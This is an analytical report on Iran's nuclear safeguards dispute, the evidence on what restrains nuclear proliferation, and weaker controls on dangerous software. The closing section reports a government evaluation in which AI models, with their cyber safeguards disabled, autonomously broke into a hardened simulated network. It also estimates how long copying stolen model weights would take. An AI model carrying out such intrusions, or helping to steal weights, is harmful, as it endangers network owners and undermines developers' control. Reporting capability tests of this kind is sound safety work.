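The verified part alone comes to 10.4 significant quantities. Both results are slightly too high if some of the material was enriched to below 60 per cent. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent, which would add at most 1.5 significant quantities.

### June 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The finding was based on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, not on its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

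The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. By the time the fighting stopped on 24 June, Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

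On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the snapback of UN sanctions. The sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Six earlier resolutions came back into force, including the order to suspend enrichment. The sanctions legally bind every UN member, but Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the snapback was valid.

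Iran did not carry out the Cairo agreement. In November 2025 the Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated.

### Continuity of knowledge

"Continuity of knowledge" is the inspectors' term for an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered nuclear material since they measured it. They build this record from seals, cameras, reports and repeat visits, and use it as the starting point each time they account for the material again. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by December 2026 it had not checked Iran's stockpile for almost 18 months.

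The record is hard to rebuild because a new measurement shows only what is there now. If Iran let inspectors return, they could weigh and sample every container it showed them and compare the total with the estimate from June 2025, but they would still have to explain any difference. Bombs may have burst some containers and buried others, and Iran may have moved some before or after the attacks.

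If inspectors found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had scattered this material, and inspectors would have to search contaminated rubble to test the claim. Particles on the walls would show that the uranium had been there, but not how much of it had been scattered.

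Centrifuges are even harder to account for. The IAEA has not had access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021, so it had lost track of how many Iran had more than four years before the bombing. Inspectors could compare production records with purchases of special materials, but Iran would supply most of those records, and no camera footage exists for at least part of that time.

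Inspectors never saw the Isfahan plant, so there is no earlier record of it to rebuild. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. In early 2026 satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles might have been removing material, repairing damage or blocking the entrance against another attack.

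### The war of 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, advised them on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, though nuclear sites were a smaller part of this campaign. The IAEA recorded damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station.

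A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Grossi wanted thorough checks on Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim agreement, while Iran said they could come only after a final one, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

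The negotiators had until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but did not make enough progress. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

### The Board's votes

Russia and China have changed sides since 2006, when they helped send Iran's case to the Security Council.

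| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asks for reports on Iran's uranium and its compliance with the restored UN resolutions | 19 | 3 | 12 |
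| 10 June 2026 | Regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The June 2026 resolution recalled the previous year's finding rather than making a new one, although the Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026. The Board had delayed its report to the Security Council several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility between the June and September meetings.

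Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral in September. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers the Council unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it. The Council had already restored its main sanctions a year earlier, so snapback cannot be used again. The referral therefore fulfilled a legal duty and increased diplomatic pressure, but gave the Council no new means of making Iran comply.

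### Obstruction or self-protection?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that Iran is obstructing inspection. In their joint statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that the fighting affected the inspectors' work. But they cite the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors away from the damaged plants, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. They also say that Iran had years to answer the questions behind the 2025 finding, which came before the attacks.

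Iran replies that the countries demanding access created the obstacle. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a later statement, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to choose targets. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

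Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the September referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. This objection is weak, because the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, which it had found 15 months earlier. Russia and China could reasonably object to the timing, since Iran was still under attack, but not to the Board's power to act.

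Iran's fear of helping its attackers is more serious. The Board has asked for reports that include the "locations" of the enriched uranium, and the United States sits on the Board. Iran's attackers could therefore use a full and accurate declaration to choose targets. Iran also suspects that information held by the IAEA helped Israel identify nuclear scientists whom it later killed, according to *Iranian Foreign Minister Says IAEA Resolution ‘Disrupts’ Cooperation*, an article on Antiwar.com. Iran has not published proof.

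International law can excuse a state from a duty that events have made impossible, but only while the impossibility lasts. Iran's explanation does not fit well with its treatment of the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in early June 2026, less than two months after the ceasefire and despite the strikes nearby, so some inspection was possible. Most likely, Iran had good reason to delay access to the bombed sites during the fighting, but has also used access as leverage in negotiations. President Masoud Pezeshkian came close to saying so in September, when he offered verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

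In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had again inspected only Bushehr that quarter. In his latest report, he urged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that there were no inspectors in the country and that Iran was not considering access to the damaged sites. He added that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

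### Would Iran leave the treaty?

Iranian members of parliament have threatened for years to leave the NPT, and the attacks strengthened their argument because two nuclear-armed states bombed enrichment plants that Iran had opened to inspectors. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the presiding board, which sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that by November the debate had widened to include Iran's official policy of not seeking nuclear weapons. One senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand".

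Iran's parliament does not make the final decision on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Iran had not given formal notice of withdrawal by early December.

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as Iran is a party to the treaty, so withdrawal would end it. Security Council resolutions would still bind Iran. Iran would also lose the ability to threaten withdrawal, become harder for Russia and China to defend, and give its enemies three months' warning. These drawbacks may explain why its leaders have let the debate over withdrawal continue without acting on it. Iran can already keep inspectors away from its enriched uranium while remaining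 a member, so it would gain little in practice from leaving unless it had decided to build a bomb openly.

### Did force delay a bomb or encourage one?

The attacks probably delayed Iran's industrial programme. They wrecked plants that had taken decades to build, and Iranian officials have said the country is no longer enriching. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, while a leaked early assessment by its Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested only a few months. Eslami says Iranian experts will rebuild the damaged installations, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). If they can, the attacks delayed the programme without removing Iran's capability.

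The delay is less reassuring for a first few bombs than for a large arsenal. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the June strikes, and the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. That alone would be almost five significant quantities. Because most of the enrichment work is already done, a small hidden plant could finish it. Iran would still need working centrifuges, a way to turn the enriched uranium into metal, and a weapon design. Foreign intelligence services might also notice the work.

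It is harder to tell how the attacks changed Iran's intentions. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Since then Iran has suffered two bombing campaigns that a working bomb might have deterred. Ali Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, has been killed, and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him. Iraq's secret programme after the 1981 raid on its reactor suggests that an attack can make a government more determined to build a bomb. But Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor after its first was bombed in 2007.

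Supporters of force can argue that Iran's leaders now know that rushing to build a bomb would probably bring another attack. Fear of another attack could also persuade them that they need a bomb. Speeches in parliament don't show which effect is stronger, because members may really support a weapon or may be trying to improve Iran's position in negotiations.

Force probably delayed the programme and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a weapon. Whether it made a bomb less likely overall depends on facts that no outside government has published: how much uranium Iran can still recover, how many centrifuges it has hidden, and whether its leaders have ordered weapons work. If inspectors returned, they could help establish the first two. They could not discover a decision known only to a few leaders, but they might detect the resulting work.

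## How much of the restraint is due to these institutions?

Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a few members have been caught working on a bomb. This record is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because of what social scientists call a selection problem. States choose whether to join, and those that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay out and would have gone without them anyway.

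Imagine 100 states, of which 20 want a bomb. The other 80 all join the treaty, and so do ten of the 20. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and half of the states that want a bomb start a programme whether or not they have joined. Five of the 90 members then have a programme, or about 6 per cent, compared with five of the ten outsiders, or 50 per cent. Outsiders are nine times as likely as members to have a programme, even though the treaty has no effect.

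*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the treaty's members joined for different reasons. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but joined because of pressure from allies, offers of technology or fear of isolation. A few may have joined under one government, only for the next to regret it and find that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty can restrain only governments that want a bomb, and those governments have good reason to hide that they want one.

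### How many states tried

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) compiled a history of every state's nuclear weapons activity. He counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Of the 21 states that stopped short of acquiring deliverable weapons, 14 did so before launching a programme.

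The table shows when the ten states got their first nuclear device. It uses the date of the first test, except for Israel and South Africa, which assembled weapons without announcing a test.

| Decade | States acquiring a first device | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1950s | United Kingdom | 1 |
| 1960s | France, China, Israel | 3 |
| 1970s | India, South Africa | 2 |
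| 1980s | None | 0 |
| 1990s | Pakistan (probably able to build one in the 1980s) | 1 |
| 2000s | North Korea | 1 |
| 2010s and 2020s | None | 0 |

Interest in nuclear weapons also fell. In the late 1970s more than a dozen states were considering or pursuing them, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, which uses Bleek's data. Almost all of them stopped, and in recent years only Syria has considered nuclear weapons and only Iran has pursued them. In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), "pursuing" includes a programme that aims only at the ability to build a bomb at short notice, so the label does not mean Iran had decided to build one.

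New programmes became rare at about the same time. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterwards. If "nearly a dozen" means 11, the earlier rate would have produced about 19 more by 2014, when Miller finished his doctorate. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

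The cause of the restraint is hard to establish because several things changed within a few years. The treaty took effect in 1970, the United States began threatening proliferators with sanctions in 1976, and the main nuclear exporters published common guidelines in 1978. There were also fewer likely candidates left, since many of the states with both the means and a motive to build nuclear weapons had already tried.

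### Does joining the treaty make a difference?

Statistical studies disagree about whether members of the treaty are less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS cites a survey of 13 studies, of which six found that they were and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who made that survey, tried to address the selection problem in their own 2016 study. They used each country's circumstances in each year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired similar cases, one inside the treaty and one outside, and compared what the countries did. In the example of 100 states, they would compare the ten members that wanted a bomb with the ten outsiders that wanted one. Both groups would have the same rate of programmes, and the false effect would disappear.

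CSIS gives the study's estimates as a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year for a non-member and 1.14 per cent for a member, a nearly sixfold difference. These figures are best understood as the chance that a programme is under way, not that a new one starts. With about 186 members outside the five recognised nuclear powers, a 1.14 per cent chance of starting would mean about two new programmes a year, far more than anyone has seen. If the figures are instead the chance that a programme is under way, the members' rate implies that about two of these 186 states are pursuing weapons at any time, and the non-members' rate would imply about 12. That comparison is crude, because the study deliberately matched members with outsiders and most members have little in common with any outsider.

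The method is only as good as its measure of what governments want. Researchers can observe wars, rivalries and industrial capacity, but not a leader's private intentions. If governments that secretly wanted a bomb tended to stay out of the treaty, some of the restraint attributed to the treaty was due to its members' lack of interest. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still mean that the sixfold difference is exaggerated.

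Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may reassure both groups. Jeffrey Kaplow defends the mutual-security explanation in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), using archives on the Australian and Swiss decisions to ratify and data on membership. He argues that when states see signs that the system works, they are more confident that others will comply too. A non-member whose neighbours have all joined also has less to fear.

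In an earlier working paper, Kaplow (2014) applied the same idea to cheating. A state judges from the treaty's record how well it is likely to work in future, and this judgement matters most where the state's own security depends on whether others comply. If so, Iran's case would matter well beyond the Middle East. The idea is hard to test, however, because the record looks best when few states want a bomb, and compliance would then be high for that reason alone.

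Supporters of the treaty often make the simpler argument that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* makes this point. The claim is true only if North Korea made its first weapon after it announced its withdrawal in 2003. That is likely, but no outsider can confirm it. The argument also leaves out states that made progress towards a bomb while they were members, such as Iraq.

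### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions present the opposite selection problem, which hides their successes. The United States has sanctioned several states for their weapons programmes, and most carried on. But *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions matters more than their use. Once American law made that threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection no longer started programmes. Only states with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions had little effect on them.

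Miller tested this using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and his own list of American sanctions. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he concludes that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the late 1970s, and that this deterrence largely explains the overall decline. In ISSF, an online forum where historians and political scientists review each other's books, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions after the mid-1970s convincing.

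The main difficulty is separating the effect of sanctions from the effect of American protection. A country that relies on American troops has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has less need for a bomb of its own. Timing helps, since South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes while under American protection, before the sanctions policy existed. But the treaty and the export controls were spreading during the same years, so timing cannot show that sanctions were the main cause of the restraint.

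Deterrence also leaves little evidence. If a government never starts a programme, its archives may not record whether it feared sanctions, trusted its ally or wasn't interested. Washington never applied the threat of sanctions uniformly, and it set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan's help. Miller's theory explains the restraint of America's friends much better than that of states like Libya.

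### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

The treaty and the IAEA both promote nuclear technology, so they could increase the risk of proliferation they are supposed to reduce. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that they do. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received help under these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

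The following year, four critics replied to Fuhrmann in an exchange published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found that states were more likely to acquire the bomb if they received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapon-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. If only sensitive help is dangerous, suppliers can go on training engineers and selling ordinary reactors, but if Fuhrmann is right, even those sales carry some risk.

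The IAEA gives its members training and equipment, much of it for medicine and farming. In a 2014 study of this aid, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a higher risk of proliferation among states that received help related to the fuel cycle. This supports worries about the agency's two conflicting tasks, but it gives no reason to withhold medical aid such as radiotherapy machines.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared states that were building or operating nuclear power stations with states that were not. States with power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among states that pursued them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

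Miller accepts that power stations provide trained staff, plutonium and a civilian justification for buying equipment, but he argues that they also make cheating riskier. A country with a power programme buys from foreign companies, has visible sites that intelligence agencies can watch and usually admits inspectors. It is also more vulnerable to sanctions, because suppliers can cut off its fuel and parts. Miller credits these restraints largely to governments that worried from the start that nuclear power would spread the bomb and acted to weaken the link.

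Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because Fuhrmann looks at nuclear cooperation agreements and Miller looks at nuclear power. Iraq and Libya had Soviet research reactors but no power stations, so they support Fuhrmann's link without contradicting Miller's result. Selection affects both studies, though. A government that wants a bomb may sign cooperation agreements to help it get one, so the agreements may be partly a result of its ambitions. With only 17 weapons programmes in history, Miller could easily miss a real but moderate effect of nuclear power.

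Hymans (2011) goes further, suggesting that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. This fits his view that a programme's success depends more on management than on equipment. But his evidence comes mainly from Yugoslavia, and India's use of a Canadian reactor shows that help with reactors can greatly benefit a well-run programme.

### The rival explanations

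Each of the usual explanations for restraint accounts for some states and fails on others.

| Explanation | States it fits | States it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Little demand: most states see no use for a bomb | Most of the world | The 31 that explored the idea |
| Alliance guarantees: an ally's weapons do the job | Japan, West Germany | Britain and France, which built bombs inside NATO |
| American pressure: dependent states cannot afford a quarrel | South Korea, Taiwan | Iran, Libya and North Korea, which had little to lose |
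| Technical difficulty: states try and fail | Libya, Yugoslavia | Japan and Germany, which could build a bomb but have not |
| Norms: governments come to see the bomb as illegitimate | Sweden, at least in part | India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998 |
| The treaty and inspection: cheating becomes visible and costly | Members that wanted a bomb but feared exposure | Members that cheated anyway, such as Iraq |

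Several of these can apply to the same state. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, combine three conditions: how serious a threat a state faces, how strong it is relative to its enemies, and how well its allies protect it. A state under serious threat wants a bomb unless it can trust an ally to defend it. But a weak state without protection may never get the chance to build one, because its enemies can attack first. This helps explain why states in dangerous regions do not always acquire nuclear weapons.

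Four states that came close to building a bomb, or built one, allow a more direct test because they were clearly interested in having one. They also had capable engineers, so Kemp's and Hymans's arguments about technical difficulty explain little of what they did.

**Sweden**, which was neutral and had no formal ally, began weapons research in 1945 and planned reactors that could run on Swedish uranium and produce plutonium. The governing Social Democrats split over the bomb in the late 1950s and postponed a decision. The public then turned against the idea, and the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons. The United States also offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. By the time Sweden signed the treaty in 1968, hardly anyone in power still wanted a bomb. Domestic politics and cost explain most of Sweden's restraint, and the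 treaty made the decision harder to reverse. Some Swedish leaders also expected the United States to help them in a war, so an informal guarantee may have mattered too.

**South Korea** began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops and the government began to doubt American protection. It negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant. In April 1975, while the weapons project was still under way, it ratified the treaty, largely because its suppliers and the United States insisted. The United States then threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976. In a data set, South Korea appears as a state that joined the treaty and gave up its programme, but American threats were the more immediate cause of its restraint.

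**Taiwan** started work on a bomb in the late 1960s, after China's first test, and continued after it ratified the treaty in 1970. IAEA inspectors noticed irregularities in the mid-1970s, and Taiwan closed a reprocessing laboratory under American pressure but resumed some of the work in secret. In 1988 a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Miller uses the case to show that the threat of sanctions can stop even a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Cleary writes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that Taiwan later also accepted a legal ban on making nuclear fuel, as part of a cooperation agreement with the United States.

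**South Africa** had no protector, and apartheid increasingly isolated it. In August 1977 Soviet intelligence spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and the United States and its European allies persuaded South Africa to call it off, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, despite an arms embargo and a cut-off of American reactor fuel. It dismantled them around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending and the government wanted to rejoin the world economy. The government may also have wanted to avoid leaving the weapons to its successor. Joining the treaty later gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, but doesn't explain why it did.

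### Which findings survive

The evidence for the effect of American pressure is the strongest. South Korea and Taiwan were already working on a bomb, so a lack of interest cannot explain why they stopped, and both did so after specific American threats. But this evidence applies only to states that relied heavily on the United States, and it does not establish Miller's larger claim that the fear of sanctions accounts for most of the worldwide decline.

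Membership of the treaty probably has some effect of its own, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is the best available, and a difference that large seems unlikely to come entirely from selection. But membership can easily coincide with American pressure, as it did in South Korea. Unless a study measures that pressure well, its estimate of the treaty's effect will include the effect of the pressure.

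These studies reveal even less about the effects of inspection and export controls. Nearly every member without nuclear weapons has a safeguards agreement, and the suppliers apply the same broad rules to all of them. Without a comparable group of members that were not inspected, statistics cannot isolate the effect of inspection. Case histories are more useful. In Taiwan, for example, inspectors helped to expose the weapons work, but it took American power to stop it.

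It is also misleading to assign the institutions and the pressure each a percentage of the credit, because each would probably have achieved less without the other. The treaty gave Washington a legal standard to hold its allies to, and inspections supplied some of the evidence of whether they met it. American threats made the treaty's promises harder to break. The theory that the superpowers colluded to enforce the treaty relies on the same connection.

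The small number of cases limits all these findings. Even the basic counts are unsettled, since another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 weapons programmes instead of 17. If only two states have started programmes since 1980, discovering one more secret programme would raise that number by half. Seventeen cases are enough to show that proliferation slowed, but too few to separate half a dozen overlapping causes, let alone show how they interact.

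A loss of confidence in American protection would be a better test. Fitzpatrick, who has studied the nuclear options of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, thinks relying on the United States is safer for them than building a bomb, as long as its guarantees remain credible. All three have the industry to build one, and South Korea is already seeking more freedom to enrich uranium. If American guarantees and threats both weakened and these governments still kept their commitments, that would be much stronger evidence that the treaty restrains them, though democratic politics and public opinion could also be holding them back.

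## What controls exist on dangerous software, and why are they weaker?

Nuclear controls apply to a material that is hard to make and can be weighed. Governments have also tried to restrict some software, including encryption programs, hacking tools and AI models. Most of these rules have been narrow or short-lived, largely because anyone who has a file can copy it.

### Software compared with fissile material

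The two kinds of software that matter most here are exploits and model weights. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into a computer. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

| | Fissile material | An exploit | The weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first copy | An industrial plant | Often just the time of a few skilled people | Months of work by thousands of specialised chips |
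| Cost of the next copy | More uranium and more plant time for every kilogram | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, though running it takes powerful computers |
| Detectability | Plants are often large or leave traces, and inspectors can weigh the material | Hard to notice until somebody uses it | Training needs a large data centre, but a copy fits on a disk |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, though use may reveal it to defenders | No |
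| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, if the holder gives it up or someone seizes it | Not once others have copies, though defenders can repair the flaw | Not after publication, but a company can switch off a model that only it holds |

Controls on dangerous software are weaker mainly because software is easy to copy. A state that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb must do the same work again for a second. Anyone who has an exploit or an AI model's weights can copy them without repeating the work that produced them, and so can anyone they pass a copy to.

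Copying also defeats the accounting that IAEA inspectors rely on. A thief who takes 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, but one who copies a file leaves the original in place. An inspector would have to establish that no other copy exists anywhere, which no measurement can do.

The size of the largest models gives their owners some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying it would take about three months. This protection ends once the model is stolen, because the thief can then share the file over any connection.

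### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The agency had reportedly used it for about five years before warning Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online.

On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and displayed a demand for payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10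 billion.

Two American adversaries were therefore using an American weapon within eleven weeks of its publication, without having paid to develop it. They could also reuse the exploit after each attack. Even without a leak, using an exploit can reveal it to the target. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group linked to China had been using related NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, possibly after capturing them during an American attack.

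However, defenders could protect a computer from EternalBlue by installing Microsoft's free patch, a defence that has no nuclear equivalent. WannaCry spread because so many organisations had not installed the patch two months after its release.

### An AI model that finds its own way in

Fixing one flaw does much less to contain an AI model that can look for others. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and left without a planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

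Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A member of the public using the ordinary version against a defended company would probably do much worse.

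The $168 covers one attack, not the far larger cost of developing the model. Making the material for each weapon is the expensive part of a nuclear programme, whereas most of the expense of an AI model comes before its first use. After that, anyone with the weights can repeat the attack for the price of the computing time. OpenAI keeps these models' weights to itself, so it can filter requests and ban users. It would lose that control if somebody stole or published the weights.

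### What governments have tried to control

Several controls on software have existed, though each has had large exemptions.

| Control | Covered | Exempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Strong encryption software | Weak encryption and printed books | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Wassenaar entry on intrusion software, 2013 | Tools for creating, delivering and controlling it, and the technology to develop it | Software in the public domain and, since 2017, most sharing between defenders | Still applies, through national laws |
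| US rule on model weights, January 2025 | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Open-weight models, and closed ones less powerful than the best open-weight model | Dropped in May 2025 |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two models | Anthropic's other models and, later, some trusted users of one of the two | Ended after 18 days |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Closed American models with leading hacking ability | American open-weight models | Voluntary |

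**Encryption** was the first big test of controls on software. The United States long classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages. By the 1990s ordinary businesses needed encryption to protect payments, but American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher found one key in eight days, using computers that were otherwise idle.

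Published software was even harder to control. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP for free, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His publisher printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version into a computer.

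In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring licenses for encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. From January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government. Some reviews remain, as do bans on sales to embargoed countries.

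The controls failed partly because foreign programmers could write equally good encryption, so American companies lost sales while determined users abroad still got strong encryption. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade keys, 15 years after the rule requiring them ended.

The next export controls covered **hacking tools**. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that agree on common export lists for conventional weapons and dual-use items. Like the NSG, it works by consensus and leaves licensing to its members. In December 2013 it added an entry on "intrusion software", which covers programs that get past a device's protections to take data or run someone else's commands, because members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

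The entry covers the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It excludes the software itself, because otherwise someone who took an infected phone abroad might be exporting a controlled item. Security researchers objected mainly to the clause on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to explain to a foreign software company exactly how an attacker could use it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. International companies also feared they would need licences to discuss an attack with their own staff abroad.

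When the US Commerce Department proposed strict rules based on the entry in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. The computer company HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The United States returned to the group to renegotiate, and in December 2017 members exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on tools for operating intrusion software to cover only those used for its "command and control". The American rules took effect only in March 2022, and they allow most exports without a licence.

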